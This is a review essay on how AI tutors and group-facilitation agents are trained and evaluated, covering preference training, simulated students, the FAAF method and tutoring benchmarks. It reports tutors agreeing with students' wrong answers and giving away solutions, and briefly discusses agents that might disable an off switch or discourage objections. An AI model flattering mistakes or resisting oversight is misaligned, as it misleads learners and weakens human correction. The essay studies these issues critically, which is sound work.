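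The choice of judge can reverse a result. Petukhova and colleagues scored the same tutors with GPT-5 and with a small specialised model called LoMTL. GPT-5 rated 76% of its own replies as giving the student something to act on, while LoMTL gave that rating to 20% of them. The researchers read the replies and found that GPT-5 often revealed the full solution, which left the student with nothing to do. DPO made one of their tutors worse on every measure of teaching according to GPT-5's scores, but better on nearly all of them according to LoMTL's.

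A small comparison by human raters did not establish how much DPO adds. The raters could choose a tie, and they preferred the main tutor after DPO to its earlier version in 35% of cases.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues required four favourable verdicts, but all four came from the same model, with two prompts. They used a different model for the final test, which is a better safeguard because it can expose a tutor whose high scores depend on the training judge's mistakes.

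### The case for simulation

The usual defence of simulated students is that nothing else is affordable. One training run by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used about 2,000 problems with eight conversations each, about 16,000 in total, and cost around 400 dollars in computing. Yang and colleagues argue that recruiting a varied population of real students for this purpose would be too expensive and slow.

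A stronger argument than cost for using simulated students is that GRPO needs eight conversations that start from the same point, and a real pupil can meet a problem for the first time only once. Eight different pupils wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because the differences between them could easily outweigh the differences between the tutor's approaches. Records of past tutoring wouldn't work either, because they contain only pupils' responses to what the tutor actually said. I think the defence of simulated students is basically right for training over many turns.

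Testing a finished tutor takes far fewer conversations than training it, so the reason for using simulated students in training does not apply to testing. The Eedi trial assigned only 74 pupils to tutoring. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues recommend thorough trials with real students before any wide release, and warn that tutors trained on unrepresentative simulated students could make educational tools worse. Of the tutors in these experiments, only LearnLM had been used with students whose later, unaided work was measured.

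## Theory and simulated groups: when learners reinterpret the agent's advice

An agent that joins a group has less control over how its advice is used than a tutor with one pupil. One member may adopt half of a suggestion, another may misread it, and the group may then act on a version that the agent never proposed. Nath and colleagues claim that common preference training ignores this, and they support the claim with a theorem and experiments on simulated groups.

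### Actions that other people change

The theorem concerns a standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, the probability $P_S(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that sets how much later rewards count. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. In a group discussion, the state is the conversation so far and an action is the agent's next message. Nath and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, so progress late in the discussion counts as much as progress at the start.

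The best policy for an MDP follows from the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. Given $Q$, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest value.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended this model to a modified-action MDP by adding a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes place when the agent follows policy $\pi$ in state $s$. This action can differ from the agent's choice, as when a supervisor takes the wheel from a self-driving car that is about to leave the road. They proved that a policy satisfying the Bellman optimality equation is optimal for the same problem without modifications, so the agent behaves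 as though its choices always took effect. An algorithm that searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward does account for modifications, because the modifications change the rewards it observes.

Langlois and Everitt saw this blindness as useful for safety. An agent that takes no account of its supervisor has no incentive to hide from the supervisor or to disable an off switch. For Nath and colleagues it is a defect, because the people who modify the agent's actions are the ones it should be helping. They write the modification as

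$$P_A(a \mid s, \pi^I) = \sum_{a'} \pi^I(a' \mid s)\, \pi^C(a \mid s, a')$$

Here $\pi^I$ is the policy of the intervention agent, which joins the discussion to prompt reflection rather than supply answers. $\pi^C$ is the behaviour of the other members, who reinterpret the agent's intended message $a'$ as $a$.

The example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and the group has to turn over as few as possible to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A, which might have an odd number on its back, and 7, which might have a vowel. The 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its back, and the rule doesn't apply to D.

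Suppose one member wants to turn only A and another wants to turn 4. The agent correctly suggests turning an odd-numbered card but doesn't add that the group should leave 4 alone. The group adds 7 and settles on A, 7 and 4, which is wrong. Nath and colleagues also give partial credit, with a quarter of a point each for including the vowel and the odd number and for leaving out the even number and the consonant. A, 7 and 4 therefore scores 0.75, the same as the first member's choice of A alone, because adding 7 gains a quarter of a point and adding 4 loses one.

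### Theorem 1 and its proof

An invented calculation shows how an agent can go wrong by assuming that its advice takes effect unchanged. Suppose a direct hint is worth 1.0 to the group if members follow it, which they do with probability 0.4, and 0.2 otherwise. A question is worth only 0.8 if members take it up, but they do so with probability 0.8, and it is also worth 0.2 otherwise. The expected values are

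$$\text{hint: } 0.4 \times 1.0 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.52$$

$$\text{question: } 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

An agent that ignores the group's reaction compares 1.0 with 0.8 and gives the hint, which costs the group 0.16 on average.

Theorem 1 of Nath and colleagues concerns DPO and a wider family of methods called Ψ-preference optimisation. It states that training produces a policy of the form

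$$\pi^I(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^I(s,a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^I(s,a')/\beta\big)}$$

where $Q^I$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for the MDP without modifications. The policy is therefore optimal only if the agent's messages pass through the group unchanged. The formula turns values into probabilities, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the agent favour the highest value more strongly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an agent that values the hint at 1.0 and the question at 0.8 gives the hint 88% of the time. If it used the correct values of 0.52 and 0.68, it would ask the question 83% of the time.

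The proof starts from earlier work by Rafailov and colleagues, who showed that one can interpret a model trained with DPO as a $Q$ function over tokens, the fragments of words it writes one at a time. Nath and colleagues derive a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss, and argue that what holds for single tokens also holds for complete messages. They then note that the training updates to $\pi^I$ use only the preference pairs and do not involve $\pi^C$. Langlois and Everitt's result then implies that the trained policy ignores the modifications. Nath and colleagues state the theorem for every non-decreasing function Ψ, but their proof covers only the one that gives IPO, with a separate argument for DPO.

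The theorem does not measure how much a group loses. In the invented example, the hint becomes the better choice once members follow it more than 60% of the time, and an agent that ignores their reaction then loses nothing. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same kind of process, likewise concludes only that ignoring possible overrides is suboptimal "in general".

Real training may also differ from the theorem because the preference labels may already reflect how people respond. A rater who sees only the two messages might prefer the hint. If the rater instead judges the results after seeing what a group does with each message, the question wins 48% of comparisons, loses 40% and ties the rest. DPO trained on those labels would tend to favour the question, even though its formula has no term for the group.

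This works because the group's behaviour can become part of an ordinary MDP. If members reshape each message separately, as in the formula for $P_A$ above, one can define a new reward for the intended message,

$$R'(s,a') = \sum_a \pi^C(a \mid s,a')\, R(s,a)$$

and average the transition probabilities in the same way. A policy that is optimal for this new MDP already allows for reinterpretation. The theorem is therefore a good warning about agents trained on ratings of isolated messages. It is a much weaker objection to agents trained on what happened after each message, although labels that look one reply ahead still miss misunderstandings that surface later.

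### The Frictional Agent Alignment Framework

Nath and colleagues instead favour the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF), which Nath, Graff and colleagues introduced in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025). It trains an agent to notice frictive states, in which group members hold contradictory beliefs about something that matters to the task. For example, one member may think the group must turn over the 4 card, while another sees that the 4 can't break the rule. The agent then prompts the group to examine the disagreement, without necessarily taking a side. It might ask what the group would learn from finding a consonant behind the 4.

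Real conversations contain few such messages to learn from. *DeliData* (2021), Georgi Karadzhov, Tom Stafford and Andreas Vlachos's collection of 500 group chats about the card puzzle, has only about 3.5 probing remarks per group. Nath and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o play both the agent and the group. In each of 15 rounds, it described the current frictive state and wrote several interventions, along with the members' replies to each. It also scored every intervention from 1 to 10 for its effect on the group's progress. The highest- and lowest-scoring interventions became a preference pair.

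This produced 6,000 pairs for the card puzzle. The researchers expanded the set to 68,618 by swapping vowels for other vowels, even numbers for other even numbers, and odd numbers for other odd numbers. Two college students then judged which intervention was better in 50 of the pairs, without seeing the puzzle's solution. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance).

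GPT-4o wrote the members' replies before it scored the interventions, so the labels contain some information about how a group might reshape advice. The DPO agent in the later experiments learned from the same kind of pairs, so they don't compare an agent that had information about the group's reactions with one that had none.

The scores can also be far too high. Nath and colleagues present one intervention, rated 10 out of 10, as an example of success. The cards were 3, U, 8 and V, and the correct choice was U and 3. The group had already settled on 8, 3 and U before the agent asked whether odd numbers also mattered. Everyone agreed that they did, and the group kept the same three cards. Nath and colleagues credit the intervention with adding the 3, but the transcript shows two members proposing it earlier. The group's answer still included the unnecessary 8, the same kind of mistake as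 in the paper's own example with A, 7 and 4.

FAAF trains on the pairs with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAF}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{2\beta} - (\Delta R + \Delta R')\right)^2\right]$$

$$\Delta R = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(f_w \mid s,\phi)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_w \mid s,\phi)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(f_l \mid s,\phi)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_l \mid s,\phi)}$$

$$\Delta R' = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(f_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_w \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(f_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_l \mid s)}$$

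Here $f_w$ and $f_l$ are the winning and losing interventions, $s$ is the conversation, and $\phi$ is the written description of the frictive state. Like the DPO loss, $\Delta R$ and $\Delta R'$ both measure how far training has shifted the model towards the winner. $\Delta R$ measures the shift when the model is given the description of the disagreement, and $\Delta R'$ measures it when the model is given only the conversation.

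The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the target for the sum 5. Before training, both terms are 0 and the loss is 25. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, both with and without the description, each term becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to about 5. Pushing the sum beyond 5 would raise the loss again, whereas widening the gap always lowers the DPO loss a little.

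The reason for including $\Delta R'$ is that $\Delta R$ teaches the model how to respond to a disagreement but not how to recognise one. One can split the probability of an intervention given $\phi$ as

$$\log \pi_\theta(f \mid s,\phi) = \log \pi_\theta(f,\phi \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(\phi \mid s)$$

The last part is the same for the winner and the loser, so it cancels when training compares them. $\Delta R'$ averages over the possible disagreements, so the probability of each one still affects training.

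In a first test, GPT-4o compared single messages from the trained agents with messages from a model that had only learned to imitate the preferred interventions. On the card puzzle, GPT-4o preferred FAAF's messages 75.7% of the time and DPO's 70.8%. GPT-4o had also written the training data, and no group replied to the messages. Nath and colleagues left studies with people to future work and warned that too much friction could halt a collaboration.

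### Simulated groups with the card puzzle

The later experiments let the conversation continue after each intervention. Nath and colleagues ran 50 conversations of 10 rounds for each agent. All the agents were versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini played each group member. In the resistant condition, the researchers prompted members to pretend to accept the agent's advice while continuing with their original reasoning.

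The table gives the share of correct final choices and the average partial credit. Two of the agents learned only by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning copies single messages, while behaviour cloning copies the sequence of good interventions across a whole conversation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is reinforcement learning with a reward model.

| Training method | Correct, ordinary partners | Correct, resistant partners | Partial credit, ordinary | Partial credit, resistant |
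|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.5% | 28.3% | 80.6% | 70.2% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| Behaviour cloning | 36.9% | 47.4% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 82.5% | 77.4% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 85.1% | 84.4% |

FAAF did best in every column. With resistant partners, its groups found the right cards 52.6% of the time, against 42.8% for DPO. The DPO groups agreed slightly more, sharing 20.1% of the possible beliefs about the cards on average, compared with 19.6% for FAAF. Members of FAAF groups also changed their minds more often between rounds (32.9% against 27.6%). Nath and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the FAAF groups were reflecting while the DPO groups agreed too early. A half-point difference in agreement is very weak evidence for that, and changing one's mind doesn't always lead to improvement.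 With ordinary partners, PPO groups changed their minds most and improved least.

The results support FAAF as a training method better than they support the theorem's explanation of why it does better. If resistance exposes a weakness in DPO, DPO's results should get worse when partners resist. Its partial credit fell by 3.7 points, compared with 0.7 for FAAF, but its share of fully correct answers rose by a point, and IPO's rose by almost four. Behaviour cloning, which uses no preference pairs, gained more than ten points and overtook DPO.

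The gap between FAAF and DPO is also less certain than the published standard errors of about 1.3 points imply. Fifty independent yes-or-no results near one half would have a standard error of about 7 points. The smaller figure makes sense only if each conversation is counted as several observations, and the appendix's formula for the other task does allow turns to be counted as independent trials. Turns in the same conversation are closely related, so chance could account for a good deal of the 9.8-point gap.

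None of this shows that the DPO agent harmed its groups. With resistant partners, DPO groups finished an average of 0.22 above their members' initial solo accuracy, and FAAF groups finished 0.25 above. The experiment had no groups without an agent, so there is no way to tell how much of either gain came from discussion alone. The human groups in *DeliData*, which had no such agent, chose the right cards 33% of the time and averaged 0.72 in partial credit, but people and copies of GPT-4o-mini are too different for a direct comparison.

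### Simulated groups with the block task

In the second task, three participants are told that a red block weighs 10 grams and work out the weights of four others, which are 10 (blue), 20 (green), 30 (purple) and 50 grams (yellow). GPT-4o read each conversation and listed the statements that everyone accepted, such as "green is heavier than red", and the researchers checked these against the true weights. The error-adjusted total is the number of shared beliefs, reduced according to the fraction that are wrong.

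| Partners | Agent | Shared beliefs at the end | Wrong, average over rounds | Error-adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | DPO | 5.71 | 16.6% | 4.91 |
| Ordinary | FAAF | 5.14 | 7.1% | 4.58 |
| Resistant | DPO | 5.76 | 8.4% | 5.33 |
| Resistant | FAAF | 8.30 | 7.8% | 7.82 |

With ordinary partners, DPO groups had more than twice the share of wrong beliefs that FAAF groups had, yet their error-adjusted total was slightly larger. Which agent did better depends on how much harm a wrong belief does. In a lesson, a wrong belief is often worse than a missing one, but the adjusted total counts them the same. A pupil who wrongly thinks the yellow block weighs 40 grams may reject later evidence, while a pupil with no view can weigh it. On that basis FAAF's result is preferable, although its groups also settled fewer questions.

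Resistance again had effects the theory doesn't predict. The share of wrong beliefs in DPO groups halved, and FAAF groups ended with 8.3 shared beliefs instead of 5.1. Nath and colleagues suggest that resistant members kept rephrasing the agent's claims until the group settled on a stable version. That is plausible, but the results could also be partly an artefact of the measurement, because members told to sound agreeable would produce more statements that GPT-4o could count as shared.

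It is also unclear how the simulated groups learned anything about the blocks. People doing this task put blocks on a balance scale and see which side drops. The published prompt gives a simulated member the red block's weight and the conversation so far but no scale readings, so any weighing has to take place in text that the models make up.

### FAAF's advantage is measured, not proved

Nath and colleagues write that FAAF "explicitly models how interlocutors reinterpret interventions", but the loss doesn't literally do this. It contains the conversation, the disagreement and two interventions, but no term for $\pi^C$. Without $\Delta R'$, it becomes IPO with a description of the disagreement added to the prompt, and IPO is one of the methods that Nath and colleagues use Theorem 1 to criticise. Adding $\Delta R'$ helps the model learn which disagreements matter, but it doesn't represent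 what members do with the agent's advice. The paper doesn't prove that FAAF produces an optimal policy when a group modifies the agent's messages.

Some evidence suggests that both terms help. In Nath and colleagues' earlier tests on the card puzzle, a reward model preferred full FAAF to IPO in 79.6% of comparisons, but preferred FAAF with either term alone in only about 54%. The simplest explanation of the results is that FAAF is better at finding the disagreement that matters and asking about it, which would be useful whether or not members reinterpret its advice.

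The simulated partners are a further reason for caution. GPT-4o-mini's training data probably contains many copies of the solution to Wason's card puzzle, while most pupils have never seen it. The resistance is also artificial, because the models were instructed to feign agreement, whereas a pupil who misunderstands a hint is sincerely trying to use it. The same prompt included an instruction to use the agent's suggestions where relevant, and on the card puzzle the researchers dropped the instruction to resist in the final round, when members submitted their answers.

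Groups of language models may also agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes replays of the human discussions in DeliData with models in place of people. This bias matters here because agreement is one of the main things Nath and colleagues measured.

Their agents also had to speak in every round, so the experiments didn't test whether an agent can recognize when to stay quiet. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) reports that human facilitators tend to be cautious about interrupting, while language models intervene too often. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) proposes treating each interruption as an action that takes time and effort and may have delayed effects. The agent would then decide whether to speak before deciding what to say, and it might do best to stay silent when a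 group is already reasoning well.

Even an agent that predicted the group's reactions perfectly could be a bad teacher. Suppose it can also ask a very easy question. Members take it up with probability 0.95, and it is worth 0.75 if they do and 0.2 if they don't. Its expected value is 0.72, higher than the 0.68 for the harder question. If the reward is progress on the task, the agent will prefer the easy question, just as the tutors trained on a simulated student's success did. Langlois and Everitt's concern about supervisors also applies, because an agent rewarded for what the group actually does has a reason to discourage objections, which get in the way of its plan. Allowing for reinterpretation helps learners only if the agent is also rewarded for their own reasoning.

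### Training the partners instead

In a companion paper, *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained the group members and kept the intervention agent fixed. A good member should use sound advice and resist bad advice. In one example, the cards are U, S, 8 and 9, and a member plans to turn only U. The agent suggests turning 8 as well, which is useless. A naive member follows this advice, while a more careful one works out that the second card should be 9.

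Their Theorem 3.2 states that members trained with DPO, IPO or standard reinforcement learning are generally suboptimal when some of the advice they receive is bad, unless the influence of the advice is trivial or "perfectly captured in the reward structure". This exception leaves the same gap as in Theorem 1, because a reward based on the advice's consequences may already capture much of its influence.

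Their method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), uses reinforcement learning with an extra penalty. The model writes a reply after reading the agent's advice. The researchers then add a few sentences to the prompt stating that the advice will definitely not improve the model's performance, and calculate how likely the same reply would be in that case. The objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t U_t\Big] - \lambda_H D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_C \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_{\text{Intent}} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_C \,\|\, \pi_C^{\text{CF}})$$

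$U_t$ is progress on the task in round $t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The middle term keeps the model $\pi_C$ close to a reference model, and the last term keeps it close to $\pi_C^{\text{CF}}$, the same model when told that the advice is useless. As a result, a member gets little reward for following advice merely because it came from the agent.

Nath and Krishnaswamy tested each kind of member in 100 conversations per task, with GPT-4o as the intervention agent. In the card task, ICR members averaged 0.88 in partial credit, compared with 0.82 for DPO members. In the block task, ICR members scored 14.1, compared with 9.6 for DPO members, on a measure that combines the number of shared beliefs with their accuracy. ICR members also scored higher when members could state their choices but not discuss them.

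The penalty needs careful tuning. A weight of 0.2 worked best. At 0.01, members had trouble telling good advice from bad, and at 1.0, they prioritized consistency too heavily and did worse on the task. The result at 1.0 makes sense, because a member who gives the same answer whatever the agent says can't be misled by bad advice but can't benefit from good advice either.

Nath and Krishnaswamy suggest that such members could help test the advice of AI tutors. They might test it more rigorously than models that accept everything, but ICR trains them to solve the task rather than behave like pupils. If they filter out bad hints, the test would miss the harm those hints could do to real pupils. The experiments also used only 8-billion-parameter models and a single intervention agent, and involved no people.

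### Tests with people

Research on human groups is at an early stage. *A Methodological Framework for Capturing Cognitive-Affective States in Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes nine groups of three adults who weighed real blocks. Some groups worked with an AI agent that prompted them to pause and reflect. Nine groups are far too few to estimate the agent's effect reliably.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 414 adults in 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each member saw some facts that the others also had and some that the others lacked, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate. The group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

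OpenAI's GPT-5 facilitated two thirds of the groups without access to the facts about the candidates. After new messages, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. It sent a message only if the best option scored above 70 out of 100. It wrote to everyone together in some groups and to each member privately in others.

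Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with each version of it. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with the facilitator (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), so the benefit could be modest or very large. When GPT-5 addressed the whole group, members also revealed an average of 2.3 of their private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator.

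A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the improvement may have come from winning over a last dissenter rather than better reasoning. Still, agreement and accuracy rose together here, whereas Nath and colleagues associate faster agreement with more mistakes.

The experiment by Córdova and colleagues doesn't test FAAF or compare training methods, because both versions of the facilitator used the same prompted model. It does count against the idea that a general-purpose assistant needs special training in friction to help a group. The participants were adults recruited online, although other researchers have tried group agents with pupils. Córdova and colleagues measured each group's decision with the facilitator present, but didn't give the groups a second decision without it, which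 could have shown whether members had learned to ask one another for missing facts.

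## Tests of how models behave as tutors

Researchers compare the models that pupils might use by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases given to every model under the same conditions. In a tutoring benchmark, the model responds to a real lesson transcript cut off at the tutor's turn, a script of student messages written in advance, or a simulated student that reacts to the tutor. A human or AI judge then grades the model's replies using a rubric that defines good and bad teaching.

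The rubric in *EduFair-Bench* (2026) defines exactly what counts as leaking an answer. If a pupil has to work out 2 × 12, a tutor leaks the answer by writing "24" or by writing "20 + 4", which leaves only a trivial step. Asking a question, hinting at a direction or confirming something the pupil has already said doesn't count as a leak.

For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google had 189 educators play learners in conversations with pairs of models, and 206 experts then chose the model that had supported the learner better. Most benchmarks use an AI judge instead, which makes testing each new model cheaper than it would be with human judges.

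A benchmark can test whether a finished model shows the behaviour that a training objective is suspected of producing. To show that preference training caused the behaviour, researchers must test the same model before and after that training. A benchmark also can't show how the behaviour affects pupils, because no pupils take part. Adak and colleagues found that researchers often evaluate teaching behaviour but much more rarely measure human learning gains, especially gains that last or carry over to new problems.

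### Solving and teaching

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that are good at mathematics are also good at teaching it. Some of its seven tasks measure problem solving, and others measure whether a model can find and correct a student's mistake. In the teaching tasks, the model writes the next reply in a real tutoring conversation, and a small reward model compares it with the human teacher's reply. A score of 50% means that the reward model preferred the model's replies as often as the teacher's.

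| Model | Solves the problem alone | Solves it after a student's wrong answer | Preferred to the teacher, short dialogues | Preferred to the teacher, longer dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 13% | 64% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 19% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 84% | 50% | 46% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 74% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 49% | 6% | 5% |
| SocraticLM 7B | 73% | 23% | 39% | 28% |

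Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between expertise and teaching. The last two rows give the clearest support for it. SocraticLM is a version of Qwen2.5-Math trained for teaching, and that training raised its teaching score from 6% to 39% but lowered its solving score from 88% to 73%. Across all eight models they tested, though, the correlation between solving and teaching in short dialogues is about −0.06, so the two abilities look unrelated rather than opposed. In *Beyond Helpfulness*, Yao, Zheng and Li combined several of the benchmark's scores for eight models and got a correlation of 0.42, but with so few models, even that could easily be chance. LearnLM did well at both solving and teaching, so a developer doesn't have to give up one for the other.

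Most models also did worse in longer dialogues, where simple questioning may no longer be enough. These models are now old, but *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer ones, which excelled at tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply teaching principles.

The most direct evidence about preference training comes from the test Macina and colleagues used to choose their judge. They took 482 conversations in which an expert teacher had rewritten a novice's reply, and checked how often each judge picked the expert's version. Novices tended to correct the student's mistake by giving the answer, while experts used hints and questions. Two leading reward models for general chat did only slightly better than chance. A small model they trained on teaching preferences picked the expert's reply 84% of the time.

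The reward models' chance-level performance at distinguishing expert teachers from novices supports the first step of the argument that preference training can harm learners. Training a tutor with such a reward model wouldn't steer it towards expert teaching. However, chance-level performance also means that these reward models didn't consistently score bad teaching above good teaching.

### Agreement with wrong answers

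The second column of results in the table is relevant to sycophancy. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of problems alone, but only 19% when the conversation already contained a student's wrong answer. Part of the drop may be an artefact of marking, because a model in the middle of a tutoring chat may give a hint instead of a final answer. GPT-4o fell only from 90% to 84%, so a student's mistake does not always cause a large drop.

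*Check My Work?* (2025) isolates the effect of the student's opinion by changing only what the student says about the answer. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose by as much as 15% when the student mentioned the right answer and fell when the student suggested a wrong one. More capable models were less affected. The effect is also unfair, because students who already know the answer get better help than those who hold a misconception.

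A tutor can also approve a mistake because it doesn't recognise the error. *TutorGym* (2025) tested four models on individual steps of students' work, and none beat chance at recognising incorrect steps. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, seven models gave feedback on proofs in propositional logic, where software can determine exactly which steps are valid. The models were almost perfect on the best possible steps, but they too often approved incorrect solutions and rejected valid ones that took a longer route.

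A model that simply agreed with students would have approved the longer route too, so the wrongful rejections suggest that the models were comparing the student's work with a standard solution instead of following the reasoning. Training a model to be less agreeable would not fix that, and might make it reject even more valid work. A pupil, however, would not see a difference between the two faults, because the tutor confirms the misconception in both cases.

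### Failure rates in SafeTutors

Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) attempted a much broader list of harms in *SAFETUTORS*, a benchmark covering mathematics, physics and chemistry. It divides harm into 11 dimensions with 48 sub-risks. Cognitive harm, for instance, includes doing the student's thinking, and metacognitive harm includes leaving the student dependent on the tutor to check every answer. The "pedagogical relationship" dimension covers excessive trust in the AI, loss of the learner's independence and emotional attachment.

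In one of their examples, a student has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor suggests substituting 2 into the equation to check. An unsafe one replies that x is 5 and writes out the derivation, which is correct and clear but leaves the student nothing to do.

The team took existing science and mathematics questions and had a model add student messages that invited a particular kind of harm. GPT-5.2 then removed cases that did not seem risky enough. This left 3,135 single exchanges and 2,820 dialogues of five to eight turns, in which the student gradually moves towards the risky request. The failure rates therefore describe how models respond to difficult students, not how often they fail in ordinary lessons.

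The researchers tested ten open models, from the 4-billion-parameter Phi-3 to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three AI judges voted on whether each response was harmful. In a check by two doctoral students with teaching experience, the kappa was 0.76, fairly high for such a subjective judgement.

Single replies often failed, and the open models commonly had failure rates between 60% and 90% on most dimensions. Hazra and colleagues write that every model exceeded 60% on at least five dimensions, but their own results contradict this for GPT-5-mini, which exceeded 60% on two dimensions in physics, three in chemistry and one in mathematics. Larger models did not reliably fail less often. Across 33 combinations of subject and dimension, the largest Qwen2.5 model failed less often than the 7-billion-parameter version in 17, more often in 14 and equally often in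 two.

These rates are high partly because the definition of harm is broad. In a separate measure, Qwen2.5 72B gave away the answer in 37.9% of its chemistry replies, while two other large models did so in only 14% to 16%. Many of the failures must therefore be omissions, such as not asking the student to reflect. Hardly any model challenged the student to think further. These omissions are a real weakness, but a parent told that a tutor was "harmful" 80% of the time would probably imagine something worse.

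Long dialogues usually had higher failure rates than single replies. The average rose by about 6 points in physics and chemistry and by 11 in mathematics. Here are some of the physics results for the largest open model and for GPT-5-mini:

| Harm dimension | Qwen2.5 72B, single reply | Qwen2.5 72B, long dialogue | GPT-5-mini, single reply | GPT-5-mini, long dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | 73% | 82% | 73% | 91% |
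| Motivational | 64% | 59% | 33% | 98% |
| Instructional alignment | 60% | 25% | 19% | 75% |
| Informational | 47% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| Pedagogical relationship | 19% | 59% | 9% | 93% |

Averaged over the 11 dimensions, GPT-5-mini's failure rate in physics rose from 34% in single replies to 74% in long dialogues, and the other subjects were similar. It looked much safer than the open models in single replies, but in long physics dialogues it did slightly worse than their average of about 71%. Informational harm, which includes fabricated facts and misleading explanations, fell sharply in long dialogues for most models, so the failures there seem to come more from how the models teach than from false statements.

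The most quoted result is that "pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in dialogues. This result covers only the pedagogical relationship dimension, which accounts for 182 of the 2,820 dialogues. The single exchanges and the dialogues are also different test cases, so the rise doesn't mean that the same conversations deteriorated.

Length alone could produce much of the rise. The published percentages are consistent with one verdict per dialogue. If a single bad reply is enough to fail a dialogue, and every reply has an independent 17.7% chance of being bad, the chance of failing a dialogue with $n$ replies is

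$$1 - (1 - 0.177)^n$$

That is 62% for five replies and 79% for eight, even if the tutor's behaviour doesn't change from turn to turn. A pupil in a long conversation still meets more bad replies, so the result isn't harmless, but it gives little support to the idea that tutors get steadily worse as a conversation continues.

Hazra and colleagues also had an AI judge estimate whether students learned more, and the scores were low throughout. The students' messages were generated in advance, so they could not learn anything, however good the tutor was.

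### What judges reward

Benchmarks and training often rely on the same kind of AI judge, so a judge that can't recognise good teaching is a problem for both. General reward models performed near chance on MathTutorBench, which suggests that ordinary judgments of helpfulness may barely reflect the quality of teaching. For example, the best and worst of several tutors could be 2.3 points apart in teaching quality but only 0.25 points apart in judged helpfulness.

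If these invented scores were rewards in the usual formula for preferences, the best tutor would win 91% of comparisons with the worst given the gap of 2.3 points, but only 56% given the gap of 0.25, assuming the two measures rank the tutors in the same order. A developer who collected helpfulness verdicts would get a weak and noisy signal about teaching. Some algorithms, including GRPO, rescale small differences, so a weak signal could still work if its direction were consistently right.

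A judge could also count a direct answer as helpful even when it leaves the student little to do. Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work*, found that in real chats with programming students, productive work followed direct answers less often than any other type of reply. But students who only want to finish may be more likely to ask for direct answers.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared AI models' ratings of lessons with how much pupils had learned. Sixteen models rated transcripts of mathematics lessons that human teachers had given to American fourth and fifth graders. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. The study also used each teacher's value-added score, an estimate of how much the teacher's pupils progressed over a year compared with similar pupils elsewhere.

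They compared the order in which two sources ranked the lessons, using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

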